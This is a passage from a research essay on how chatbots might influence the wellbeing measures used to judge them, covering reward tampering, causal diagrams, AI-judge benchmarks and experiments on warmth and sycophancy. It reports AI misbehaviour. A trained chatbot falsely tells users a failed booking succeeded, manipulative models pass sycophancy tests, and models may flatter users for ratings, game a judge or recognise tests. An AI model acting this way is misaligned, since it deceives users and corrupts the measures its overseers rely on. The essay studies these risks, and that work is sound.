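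In the job example, a chatbot trained on the rating may have an incentive to change the user's mood and beliefs, since both lie between its replies and its reward. It has no incentive to improve the user's month, because no path runs from the month to the rating. If the survey answer were the reward instead, wellbeing would lie on two of the three paths. The chatbot could then gain by giving good advice, though it could still gain by persuading the user that things had gone well.

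The theorem covers one decision at a time, but choosing a whole policy counts as one decision, so the decision node can represent everything that training determines. It can also represent a developer's choice of which version to release. Training and the release choice need separate diagrams. If a developer picks versions by their survey scores but never trains on the survey, only the developer's diagram has a path from the decision through users' beliefs to the goal.

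Everitt and colleagues describe the method's limits. It requires already knowing the causal relationships, and causal diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change over time. The diagrams also don't show which of two incentives is stronger, so a path that adds 0.01 to a rating looks the same as one that adds a whole point.

### Can it, would it gain, and does it?

People who disagree about whether a measure is trustworthy are often answering different questions. They may be asking whether the system can affect the measure other than by changing wellbeing, whether some optimizer would gain from doing so, or whether the system does so now.

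The answers can differ in a given case. A model that will start training on thumbs ratings tomorrow can affect them and would gain by doing so, but it may not affect them much yet. If no developer ever sees the answers to a survey, nobody gains from inflating them, but a chatbot that learned to flatter users from some other reward can still inflate them. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exclude such side effects from their definition, under which every optimal policy might change a variable X in the same way without there being any incentive to control it.

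The diagram can only establish a "no" to the first two questions. If the diagram is right and has no directed path from the system to the measure, the system cannot affect the measure. If there is a path, the system may still have no influence. Only observation and experiment can answer the third question, and routine tests may not be enough. Williams and Carroll found that their manipulative models often did no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than they had before training.

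### When the measure is also the reward

The most worrying case is when the system can directly influence a measure that also determines its reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) analyse this as tampering with the input to a reward function. A reward function receives only some information about the world. The agent tampers with this input if it changes how the information relates to the facts, beyond the range of variation the designers intended. In one of their hypothetical examples, a self-driving car discovers a fault in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at the destination, and stops driving. In another, a simulated robot is meant to collect diamonds but can earn more reward by sticking pictures of diamonds to its camera lens.

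When a chatbot's reward depends on what people say about their lives, it can increase its reward by getting them to describe an unchanged life more favourably. This is like a system monitored by a camera sticking a picture on the lens. It can happen whenever training favours replies that have this effect.

Two related problems need different remedies from this one. A system can tamper with the reward function itself, for example by influencing the feedback developers use to build it. Meta's reward model learned from hearts, so if Meta retrained it on hearts that a flattering chatbot had collected, the flattery would also affect the next reward model. The reward function may also reward the wrong thing. If a chatbot is rewarded for session length and writes very long replies, it isn't distorting the reading, because the sessions really are long. Protecting the channel would not help, and the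 developer would need a different measure.

It is harder to decide what counts as input tampering for chatbots than for cars. Some warmth is part of a good conversation, and a warm chatbot will get somewhat better ratings than a curt one that gives the same advice. Applying the definition requires someone to say how much of this is acceptable, and developers rarely do so in advance. Chatbots also have less incentive to avoid tampering. A robot that covers its own lens can no longer see where it is going, and the paper points out that this weakens the incentive to tamper when the agent and the reward function share their observations. A chatbot loses nothing when survey answers become less accurate, because it does not need them to hold a conversation.

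### Questions to ask about a channel

One can find the arrows for a measure by following its channel from the recorded number back to the person and asking six questions.

1. Who records it? This may be the user, a friend, a clinician or a server. Nobody can flatter a server, but the chatbot can still influence the person whose clicks it logs.
2. When? A measure that people give during a chat picks up passing pleasure and misses the consequences. A delay helps only against influences that fade.
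3. In whose presence? If the chatbot is on the screen while the user answers, it can ask for a good score, and some users will feel rude giving it a bad one.
4. Does the system speak to the person who provides the answer? It may do so at another time, or indirectly, through what the user repeats to them.
5. Does it remember earlier scores? A chatbot with access to a user's past ratings can work out what that user rewards and adapt to it without any further training.
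6. Does the score feed back into training, or into the choice between versions? This determines whether anyone gains from influencing it, and the answer can change overnight while the measure stays the same.

The table applies these questions to nine common measures. It describes typical cases, and small changes in procedure can change an entry. For example, a chatbot can influence answers to a health questionnaire much more if it reads out the questions itself.

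| Measure | Who provides it | When, and is the chatbot present? | How easily can it become a target? | Shortest path that bypasses wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs ratings | The user | During the chat; yes | Very easily, in training and selection | Reply → pleasure at the reply → rating |
| Side-by-side preferences | The user or a hired annotator | On reading two replies; yes | Very easily, since preference models learn from them | Reply → how impressive it looks → choice |
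| Session length and return visits | The company's servers | During and after use; yes | Easily, through A/B tests | Reply → open question or habit → more use |
| In-app surveys | Users who accept the invitation | Close to a chat; usually | Easily, through A/B tests | Reply → opinion of the chatbot → answer |
| Delayed surveys run elsewhere | The user | Weeks later; usually not | Only if the developer sees the results | Replies → beliefs about one's life → answer |
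| Validated scales (WHO-5, PHQ-9) | The user | Covers the past two weeks; depends on who asks | Depends on who runs the survey | Replies → how the user interprets their feelings → answer |
| Reports by friends or family | A friend or relative | Later; usually not | With difficulty | Replies → what the user tells the friend → report |
| Clinical or work records | A clinician or employer | In the course of care or work; usually not | With difficulty | Replies → decision to seek care → record |
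| Simulated conversations with an AI judge | Another AI model | After a simulated chat; no user exists | Very easily, since it needs no people | Reply → verdict |

### Ratings and side-by-side choices

A user can only rate what the chatbot appears to have done. In one of Williams and Carroll's simulations, a chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and the simulated user could not see the error. Users tended to give bad feedback when the chatbot admitted the failure. After training on their feedback, it told them that the booking had succeeded. The reply affected the rating by giving the user a false belief, and a real traveller would have discovered the truth long after giving the rating.

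When a person compares two replies side by side, their mood beforehand can't favour either one, which removes some noise. But the system can still influence the choice directly, because anything that makes a reply more pleasing makes it more likely to be chosen. A hired annotator is probably less exposed to flattery than the user, but never finds out whether the advice worked.

### Session length and return visits

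A chatbot can easily lengthen a session by ending its reply with a question, and people return to things for reasons other than benefit. Behaviour can still look more trustworthy than opinion, because measuring it doesn't rely on surveys, where people may say anything, and because people might be expected to stop using something useless.

Dependence is one such reason. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who used it most showed declines in social contact and increases in emotional dependence and problematic use. Participants decided for themselves how much to use it beyond five minutes a day, so a difficult life may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. In either case, a company that took heavy use as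 a sign of satisfaction would have counted these people among its most satisfied users.

Improved wellbeing can also reduce return visits. Someone who consults a chatbot about insomnia and then sleeps well has less reason to come back, so a fall in visits could be good news. The direction of the effect probably depends on why people use the system, since a programmer whose work is going well may return every day. An average over all users mixes these cases.

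### Surveys inside and outside the app

Phang and colleagues also surveyed ChatGPT users through an optional pop-up with 11 multiple-choice questions and received 4,076 responses. Some respondents were very heavy users of the voice mode, and the rest were a random sample of people who used it. They mainly wanted to find out whether people saw ChatGPT as a tool or a companion.

The researchers were concerned that the answers might reflect how people see themselves more than what they do, so they paired the survey with usage records. Automated classifiers, each a language model prompted to detect one emotional cue, labelled the users' voice conversations. One checked whether the chatbot had called the user by a pet name. The company stored only the labels, so nobody had to read the conversations, and matched the labels with survey answers through internal user identifiers. About 400 users had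 both survey answers and enough conversations in English. Those who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend expressed affection and sought support in a larger share of their conversations.

This pairing improves on either source alone because it suggests that people who called ChatGPT a friend were describing something that also happened in their chats. But it doesn't make the survey independent of the chatbot. A warm chatbot could lead users both to speak affectionately and to call it a friend, so the two sources would agree because they had a common cause. Phang and colleagues point out that an engaging model may express more affection whatever the user does, which would change several of the labels directly. Neither the labels nor the question about friendship measures whether anyone was better off.

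The diagram for an in-app survey also needs a node for who answers. People who had a bad experience and left never see the survey, so a chatbot that drives unhappy users away can raise its average score. In this study, voice mode was at first available only on phones, but the survey appeared only on the website, so it left out people who used only the phone app.

A delayed survey run by somebody else solves some of these problems. The researcher can contact people who have stopped using the chatbot, and the chatbot is no longer on the screen unless respondents open it to help with their answers. The chatbot can still influence the answers through respondents' beliefs, to a degree that depends on the wording. "Has the chatbot improved your life?" invites an opinion of the chatbot, while "How many nights did you sleep badly last week?" leaves much less room for one. Even so, OpenAI's *Early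 methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary of the same project, cautions that self-reports may not capture what people truly feel.

### Validated scales

The WHO-5, a World Health Organization questionnaire, asks how often five statements about feeling cheerful, calm, rested and so on were true over the past two weeks. The PHQ-9 asks how often nine symptoms of depression have bothered the person over the same period. Researchers have validated both, which means roughly that they compared the scores with other evidence, such as clinical interviews, and found a good match.

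The validation studies are excellent evidence that wellbeing affects the score, but no evidence that wellbeing is the only thing that affects it. Most participants had not spent the previous two weeks discussing their feelings with a system that might teach them new words for those feelings. A chatbot might persuade someone that constant tiredness is normal at their age, or that an ordinary bad week is a symptom. Either belief could change the person's score even if their condition stayed the same.

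The wording of both questionnaires is public and very probably appears in the training data of large language models. If a developer optimised a chatbot for WHO-5 scores, the chatbot might learn to remind users of good moments from the past fortnight shortly before they received the questionnaire. Users might enjoy this and even benefit slightly, but their scores would overstate the benefit.

### Friends, clinicians and employers

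A friend can notice things that the user would not report, such as missed dinners or a shorter temper. But the chatbot can still influence a friend's report in two ways. Friends learn much of what they know from the user, who may pass on the chatbot's view of events, and they may use the same chatbot themselves. If three in ten adults use it, and friends are no more alike than strangers, the chance that none of three chosen friends uses it is 0.7³, or about 34%. The true figure is probably lower, because friends tend to have similar habits. An assessor can ask the friends whether they use it, which adds only one question.

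Some records that professionals keep for their own purposes are safer still, but an AI system can affect others in unexpected ways without changing users' wellbeing. Suppose fewer of a chatbot's users go to hospital. They may be healthier, or the chatbot may have talked them out of going. Conversely, a chatbot that correctly urges people with chest pain to seek help will increase admissions. Because the chatbot's replies influence whether people seek care, both a fall and a rise in admissions are hard to interpret. A measure such as blood pressure at a scheduled check-up avoids most of this difficulty.

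Work records have a similar problem. An employee's output may rise because the chatbot writes the reports, and the record will look the same whether the employee is glad of the help or is bored and losing a skill. The chatbot has less influence on sick days, though it could still affect them by advising a tired user to stay at home.

### Simulated conversations with an AI judge

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) assesses chatbots without human users. It starts with 809 kinds of behaviour, 460 desirable and 349 undesirable, taken from experts' submissions and existing tests. For each one, an AI model wrote three situations, each with a teenage and an adult version. Another model played the user for up to six turns, and a third read the conversation and decided whether the behaviour had occurred. In one situation, a learner choosing between a design course and a programming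 course presses the chatbot to decide, and the judge checks whether the chatbot invites the learner to weigh the options. Testing ten chatbots produced 48,540 conversations.

This channel does not pass through wellbeing. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* states that the scores are "not direct measures of downstream effects on users". The scores are linked to wellbeing through earlier evidence about which behaviours help people, and that evidence is stronger for some behaviours than for others. The test does avoid some weaknesses of user ratings, because the system cannot raise its score by pleasing a user with compliments, and the judge can mark excessive flattery as a failure.

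It can also provide evidence on whether chatbots already use a path that someone has drawn. The ten models avoided soliciting further engagement in only 1.7% of conversations. This is a good reason to distrust session length as a measure of wellbeing, although the simulated users were pushing for failures, so the figure is not an estimate for ordinary chats.

A model could get a better verdict without behaving any better, for example if the judge favours it. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the simulated user was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and both were also among the ten models under test. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, came first and second both for showing desirable behaviour and for avoiding undesirable behaviour. They may well have deserved those rankings. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a study of AI judges that handle both text and images, found that judges tend to give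 higher scores to their own outputs. However, *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that preferences varied between judges and did not uniformly favour the judge's own family of models.

ImpactBench partly guarded against favouritism by describing the behaviour to the judge without saying whether it counted for or against the model. A judge biased towards related models would have to guess, though this would be easy for a behaviour such as excessive flattery. Human checks were fairly reassuring, as the project's own experts agreed with 80.5% of verdicts in 87 assessments, disagreed with 6.9% and were unsure about the rest. But a modest overall error rate does not rule out favouritism, because the errors could all favour the same models. Having a judge from another company score the same conversations would be a more direct check.

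A reader can also reasonably believe the large differences between models and ignore the small ones. Luna showed desirable behaviour in 74.9% of the relevant conversations and Sonnet in 73.0%, so a slight bias could reverse their order. DeepSeek V4 Flash avoided undesirable behaviour in only 29.8% of conversations, compared with Luna's 66.3%, and only very strong favouritism could explain that gap.

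A model may also recognise the test and behave differently from usual. The researchers took precautions but could not establish how often this happened. They also tested the models through programming interfaces, without the memory and standing instructions that a finished product may have.

The sixth question, about feedback into training, may become the most important for this measure. The ImpactBench paper suggests that developers could use failures to train and refine their models. If they do, the models may behave better with real people, or they may learn which phrases earn good scores from the judge, such as asking "What matters most to you?" as a formality before telling the learner which course to take. The scenarios and transcripts are on a public website, so they could also end up in training data unintentionally.

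## Measuring the influence with randomised experiments

A causal diagram can show that flattery might affect a rating, but measuring the size of the effect takes an experiment. In the basic design, the experimenter picks one behaviour, such as how much the chatbot praises people, and makes two versions of the chatbot that differ in that behaviour and as little else as possible. The experimenter randomly assigns each user to one version and compares the two groups' averages on every available measure.

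People who choose a warm chatbot may already be lonelier or more cheerful than people who choose a cool one. Random assignment spreads such differences evenly between the groups, apart from chance imbalances, which tend to shrink as the groups grow. Recording every measure in the same experiment can show which ones flattery affects. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o was also randomised, but the two versions differed in many ways, so it could not isolate the effect of flattery.

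The experimenter should check that users notice the difference in flattery, since flattery that nobody notices can't affect the measure. Users usually notice it. In an experiment in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than less sycophantic ones, a very large difference.

Detecting a small effect requires large groups. By the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), each group needs about 16/d² people, where d is the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.2 therefore requires about 400 people per group, and an effect of 0.05 requires about 6,400. A study with 50 people per group would probably miss effects of either size, so a finding of "no significant effect" on wellbeing does little to rule them out.

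### How far a developer could move a measure

One experiment measures the effect of one change, but a developer can make many. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a quantity that covers all of them. They wanted a way to assess the power of digital platforms without first having to define a market, which competition lawyers find difficult. Performative power is the largest average change in people's data that a firm's available actions can cause:

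P = max over f of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is a person's data as things stand, and z_f(u) is the data the same person would produce if the firm took action f. The function dist is any suitable measure of difference, and E averages over chance. For a video site, z could be the hours someone spends watching a certain genre, and f could be a new way of ranking videos.

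To adapt the definition to a single wellbeing measure, let the data be the person's reading M(u) and use the absolute difference:

P_M = max over f of the average over people u of E|M_f(u) − M(u)|

Suppose a developer could make its chatbot warmer, which would move the average user's rating by 0.2 points, or have it ask for good ratings, which would move the rating by 0.7 points. If these are the only options, P_M is 0.7, even if the developer has only ever tried warmth. P_M therefore captures the part of causal distance that concerns what an optimizer could do later, as in the example of the waiter who has not yet thought of giving away desserts.

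Hardt and colleagues point out that testing any one action gives a lower bound on performative power. The bound can be loose because an experiment compares group averages, in which changes in opposite directions cancel out. If flattery raises half the users' ratings by a point and lowers the other half's by a point, the average effect will be zero. But a developer who can tell the two groups apart could flatter only the first and raise the overall average by half a point. In a theoretical market model, Hardt and colleagues find that the ability to personalise increases a firm's power, while competition reduces it.

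A firm with little performative power can't gain much by changing people's behaviour, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call steering in *Performative Prediction* and contrast with learning. A video site can predict its viewers' behaviour more accurately by learning what they like or by steering them towards more predictable habits.

The drawback of using performative power to judge a wellbeing measure is that it also counts changes in the reading that occur because people are better off. An assessor wants the same maximum with each person's wellbeing held fixed. No experiment can hold wellbeing fixed, although some come close.

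### Four weeks with a warm or a cold chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a good example of such an experiment. The researchers varied what they call relationship-seeking (here, "warmth"), which includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user.

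Instructing a chatbot to be warm gives the experimenter poor control, because users can ask it to behave differently. Kirk and colleagues instead used a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added to the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. They trained the vector on pairs of warm and cold replies and multiplied it by a strength, λ. At λ = +1 the model was very warm, at −1 it was formal and distant, and at 0 it behaved as usual. When simulated users demanded a different style, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that perceived warmth rose steadily with λ and that the replies stayed coherent.

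In the main experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to λ = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether participants discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Of those who started the four-week study, 91% finished, with no significant difference between the groups, so unhappy users who left can't have distorted the comparison much.

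The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones. The ratings are on 100-point scales. The health scores combine several validated scales, including the WHO-5, and are in standard deviations (SD).

| Measure | When people answered | Warm minus cold (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | After each conversation | +7.40 (5.35 to 9.45) |
| How likeable it was | After each conversation | +5.44 (3.42 to 7.46) |
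| How helpful it was | After each conversation | +0.22 (−1.85 to 2.29) |
| Mood, adjusted for mood beforehand | After each personal conversation | +2.53 (1.37 to 3.69) |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | Weekly | +14.48 (11.67 to 17.28) |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | After four weeks | +5.83 (3.20 to 8.46) |
| Emotional health | After four weeks | 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health | After four weeks | +0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) |

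The width of the interval for engagingness implies that people's average ratings had a standard deviation of about 21 points, so the increase of 7.40 is roughly 0.35 SD. Warmth had a moderate effect on how engaging people found the chatbot but no detectable effect on their emotional health.

The interval for health is narrow partly because the researchers measured everyone's health beforehand and adjusted for it. Comparing only the final scores would have given an interval roughly twice as wide, so the adjustment narrowed it about as much as recruiting four times as many people would have.

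### Same moment, different question

Participants rated engagingness, likeability and helpfulness together at the end of each conversation, on the same kind of scale. The three ratings therefore did not differ in who recorded them, when, or who was present. Yet warmth raised engagingness by 7.40 points and barely changed helpfulness. How much an AI system can influence a rating therefore depends on the question people answer, as well as on where and when they answer it.

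One possible reason is that people rating a conversation from "boring" to "engaging" describe what it was like, including its warmth, whereas people rating it from "unhelpful" to "helpful" may compare it with something they needed.

Over the month, the warm versions' advantage in engagement ratings shrank by 62%, from 11 points in the first session to about 4 in the twentieth. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session while those of the cold versions rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the change came from people coming to find the cold versions more engaging. A developer who compares versions by first impressions will overestimate how much users will prefer the warm ones later.

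Attachment followed a different pattern. Each week, participants said how sad they were that the week's conversations were over, and this sadness grew over the month, somewhat faster with warm versions. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which is another reason not to treat return visits as a sign of satisfaction.

The choice of topic could move ratings and health in opposite directions. In the first session, people who discussed personal matters found the AI 2.6 points more engaging and 3.9 points more likeable than people who discussed policy did. But after four weeks, their emotional health was 0.06 SD worse than that of the policy group. This difference is small, and a non-randomised comparison with the single-session group suggests that the policy conversations may have helped people, rather than that the personal conversations harmed them. Either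 way, a developer who relied on first-session ratings would have favoured the topic that led to worse emotional health.

Memory did not significantly change any of the three ratings, although participants clearly noticed it. This doesn't contradict the prediction that personalisation increases a firm's power. Kirk and colleagues used memory to make conversations more personal, whereas a developer could use it to learn what raises each user's ratings.

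These results don't establish that developers can rely on helpfulness ratings, because a model can influence them by agreeing with users as well as by being warm. The steering affected both warmth and agreement, with the model's score on tests of sycophancy rising from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. But half the participants discussed policy with a model that always argued in favour of the proposal, which left less room for agreement to affect their ratings.

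### Does flattery raise ratings?

Experiments on flattery seem to disagree about this. Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each experiment compared flattery with.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. (A 2025 preprint covered two of them, with 1,604 people.) In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the endorsing chatbot rated its replies 0.46 points higher for quality and were 0.61 points more inclined to return. In the other two experiments, participants read about a dispute and imagined being the person whom online readers had judged to be in the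 wrong. They then read a single reply, which they rated higher if it took their side, by 0.64 points in one experiment and 0.90 in the other.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Some had no chatbot, and the rest held 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one. A second model call removed any validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful than people with the neutral one, so flattery does raise helpfulness ratings in some settings. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. These people were more likely than the others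 to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

Two other experiments used an ordinary chatbot as the baseline, and their results were less favourable to flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the same model: an objective one, the default, and two degrees of sycophancy. Another 198 people used the versions for feedback on their writing. In the policy discussions, people rated the objective version clearly lower than the default for respect and satisfaction, but rated neither sycophantic version significantly higher than the default.

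Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to divide money with a stranger or invest savings. People first said which way they were leaning, then talked to a default chatbot, talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic, or had no chat before deciding. About 62% of the default chatbot's arguments supported the person's leaning, compared with 77% of the more sycophantic chatbot's. People found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot for a later task, though this difference was only marginally significant. The choice had real consequences because a random 1% of participants got what they had asked for.

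| Experiment | Comparison | Change in ratings with more flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Endorsing instead of disapproving | Quality +0.46 to +0.90 (7-point scale) |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic instead of neutral | Higher for helpfulness and feeling understood |
| Naveed and Fain | Default instead of objective | Satisfaction +0.64, respect +0.78 (5-point scale) |
| Naveed and Fain | Sycophantic instead of default | No significant change |
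| Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic instead of default | Usefulness −0.07, enjoyment −0.03 (5-point scale) |

These results are consistent with each other if ratings rise as a chatbot goes from critical to ordinarily agreeable, then level off or fall slightly. In both experiments that used a default model, that model was already sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models and found that every one gave more supporting than opposing arguments, with no significant trend since 2024.

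The topic may explain part of the difference too. Cheng's and Ibrahim's participants discussed personal situations, where reassurance is probably more welcome than in a tax calculation. None of the four experiments varied both the topic and the baseline, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Naveed and Fain's groups had only about 50 people each, too few to rule out a modest gain from extra flattery. With about 10,000 conversations, Conlon and Schwardmann could rule out such a gain in usefulness, at least for their tasks and degree of sycophancy.

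To find out how much flattery raises ratings, an experimenter has to compare the current model with a much less flattering one, rather than with one that flatters slightly more. A developer who optimises ratings will keep adding flattery for as long as it raises them. By the end, a little more will make no difference, because the ratings will already include most of what flattery can add. A flat response to extra flattery therefore doesn't show that the ratings are safe from its influence.

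### What flattery does to people's lives

Some of the rise in ratings might be deserved, if flattery makes people better off. The evidence mostly suggests that it doesn't, but this evidence is weaker than the evidence on ratings.

Cheng and colleagues found that people who got endorsement in live chats became more convinced that they had been right (by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale) and less willing to repair the relationship (by 0.49 points). Ibrahim and colleagues found that after three weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of seven). The time they spent with others did not change detectably.

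Repair intentions and satisfaction with friends are both self-reports, which the chatbot may have influenced. Someone who has just heard that they did nothing wrong may report little wish to apologise to their brother, and still phone him the next day. Cheng and colleagues have some evidence closer to behaviour, from letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. About 75% apologised or admitted fault after critical replies, compared with 50% after flattering ones. But apologising in a research task is easier than apologising in person. It is also hard to know whether the user owed anyone an apology in a real conflict where the researchers heard only one side.

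Social satisfaction may have fallen because people enjoyed their friends' company less, which a hedonist would count as a real loss. Or they may have enjoyed it as much as before but judged it by a higher standard, having grown used to an AI that always agreed with them. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the change as one of perception rather than behaviour.

The choice of baseline also affects how much harm an experiment finds. Cheng and colleagues did not test a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as agreement, so some of the difference they found may come from the disapproving chatbot persuading people that they had been wrong. An additional study by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 1,099 people, provides some support for this. A single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not lead people to blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less,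 than a conversation with a neutral one.

Conlon and Schwardmann compared sycophantic advice with no advice, and they recorded decisions, many with money at stake, instead of opinions. The default chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 SD, and made answers more accurate in tasks with a correct solution. The more sycophantic version removed most of this convergence and left people about as far apart as those who had no chat, so the extra flattery made the advice less valuable but not worse than no advice. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% expected a flattering chatbot to push users further in the direction they already leaned. The decisions were brief and mostly impersonal, so the results may not apply to someone asking about their marriage.

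### Why the total effect is not enough

A randomised experiment gives only the total effect of a change on a measure. If flattery raises a rating by 0.46 points, the experiment can't separate flattery's direct influence on the rating from any effect it has through wellbeing.

One response is to use mediation analysis, which means measuring wellbeing too and estimating how much of the effect passed through it. Ibrahim and colleagues used this method to attribute 41% of the fall in social satisfaction to a narrower gap between how understood people felt by the AI and by other people. But the experiment randomised only which chatbot people got, not the size of this gap. A quarrel with a friend, for example, could make someone feel less understood by other people and less satisfied with their social life, even if neither feeling caused the other. Randomising the chatbot doesn't rule this out,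 so the 41% depends on assumptions that the experiment can't test.

The same would apply to wellbeing and ratings, with the further difficulty that the chatbot may influence the wellbeing score itself. Several other techniques avoid parts of the problem, and they work best together.

### Cosmetic changes and impossible effects

One technique is to make a change too cosmetic to affect anyone's wellbeing. If the measure still moves, nearly all of the movement comes from direct influence.

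In one of their experiments with written disputes, Cheng and colleagues told some of the 801 participants that a reply came from a person and others that the identical text came from an AI. The human label raised quality ratings by 0.64 points out of seven and the intention to return by 0.67. A label on advice about an imagined dispute is unlikely to have improved anyone's life. Flattery raised quality ratings by 0.90 in the same experiment, so the label had about 70% as much effect.

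The label had no significant effect on repair intentions or on how right people felt they were. These answers evidently depended less on people's opinion of the adviser than quality ratings did, although the advice itself could still influence them.

Developers can't honestly label a chatbot as human, but they could vary its name, its typeface, or the pause before it replies. A measure deserves less trust if such changes affect it, but finding no effect from one cosmetic change doesn't show that the measure is trustworthy, because another may still affect it. In a companion experiment with 804 people, a warm and humanlike writing style had no significant effect on quality ratings, even though the human label did in the other experiment.

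Another technique, which epidemiologists call a negative control, is to ask about something that the system could not have changed. In Kirk and colleagues' study, half the participants used a chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations. Among these people, the warm versions seemed 13.2 points more personalised than the cold ones. The warm versions knew no more about their users, so the difference must lie in how people perceived or reported the conversations. Real memory raised people's ratings of how well the AI seemed to remember them from 33.0 to 83.6, so warmth alone had roughly a quarter of that effect.

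A wellbeing survey can easily include questions about things the AI system can't have changed, such as people's school years or the place where they lived five years ago. Suppose a flattering chatbot raises people's reported satisfaction with life by 0.3 points and with their school years by 0.1. The chatbot can't have improved anyone's school years, so it has probably made people more generous in their answers.

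Subtracting the 0.1 gives the real benefit, 0.2, only if the chatbot inflates both answers equally. It might inflate answers about the present more, since that is what people discuss with it. A negative control is therefore better for detecting inflation than for correcting it. The control question also needs to resemble the real one, because a chatbot that makes people rate their lives more generously is unlikely to change the shoe size they report.

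### Delays and doses

Asking people again later removes influence that fades, such as the pleasure of a compliment. Kirk and colleagues surveyed the single-session group roughly a month after its only conversation. By then, a warm chatbot had no detectable effect on people's intention to seek AI companionship. In the four-week study, where people answered in the same sitting as their last conversation, the effect was 5.83 points.

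The researchers did not ask the single-session group this question right after the conversation, so nobody knows whether an effect faded or never arose. A better design would randomly assign half the participants to answer immediately and the other half to answer a month later. Each person would answer only once, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer. An effect that is large at first but gone after a month was probably not a lasting improvement in anyone's life. An effect that persists is harder to interpret, because flattery can create lasting beliefs as well as pleasant moods. The delayed answers can also miss a real but brief benefit, such as a calmer evening after a bad day.

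A dose-response curve, which shows a behaviour's effect at several strengths, can also help test whether warmth affects a rating only through wellbeing. If it does, any two doses that leave people equally well off should produce the same rating. In Kirk and colleagues' study, engagingness peaked at λ = 0.5 and then fell, while health did not detectably differ between the warm and cold versions. This suggests that most of warmth's effect on engagingness did not come through wellbeing.

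The intervals from that study also allow a rough estimate of how much of the rise in engagingness was direct influence. The data are compatible with warmth having improved emotional health by at most about 0.05 SD and social health by at most about 0.10 SD. If each standard deviation of either kind of health raised engagingness by a full standard deviation, which is a very generous assumption, better health would account for at most 0.15 of the 0.35 SD rise. More than half would then be direct influence. Under a more realistic assumption about the effect of health, nearly all of the rise would be direct influence.

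This calculation assumes that the health scales captured what matters. A hedonist could object that warmth also improved people's mood after conversations, by 2.53 points on average, and that pleasant moments count whether or not a monthly questionnaire detects them. People also answered the health questions soon after their final conversation, and the warm chatbots may have changed how they answered, which could have hidden some real improvement.

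Experiments with only two doses can miss an influence. At the end of the study, participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The researchers used this choice as a behavioural sign of attachment. It did not differ significantly between warm and cold versions. But across the full range of warmth, the share who stayed to say goodbye was highest for moderately warm versions and rose again at the coldest setting, a clear response to warmth that was lost in averaging.

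Researchers can also use a curve to see where current products stand. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the median model released in 2025 was about as warm as their own model at λ = 0.28. Engagingness peaked at λ = 0.5, so developers could probably still have made their chatbots more engaging by making them somewhat warmer.

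## Testing what the system learns when it is trained on a measure

In each of these experiments, researchers varied something they had already thought of, such as warmth or flattery, but training can raise a score in ways nobody anticipated. Before Meta trained a chatbot on hearts, few people would have proposed an experiment on how often it says goodbye. Today's model may also barely use a strategy that would raise the score a lot, so testing it can make a measure look safer than it is. A more direct test is to train a copy of the system on the measure and see what it learns.

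### Increasing the pressure

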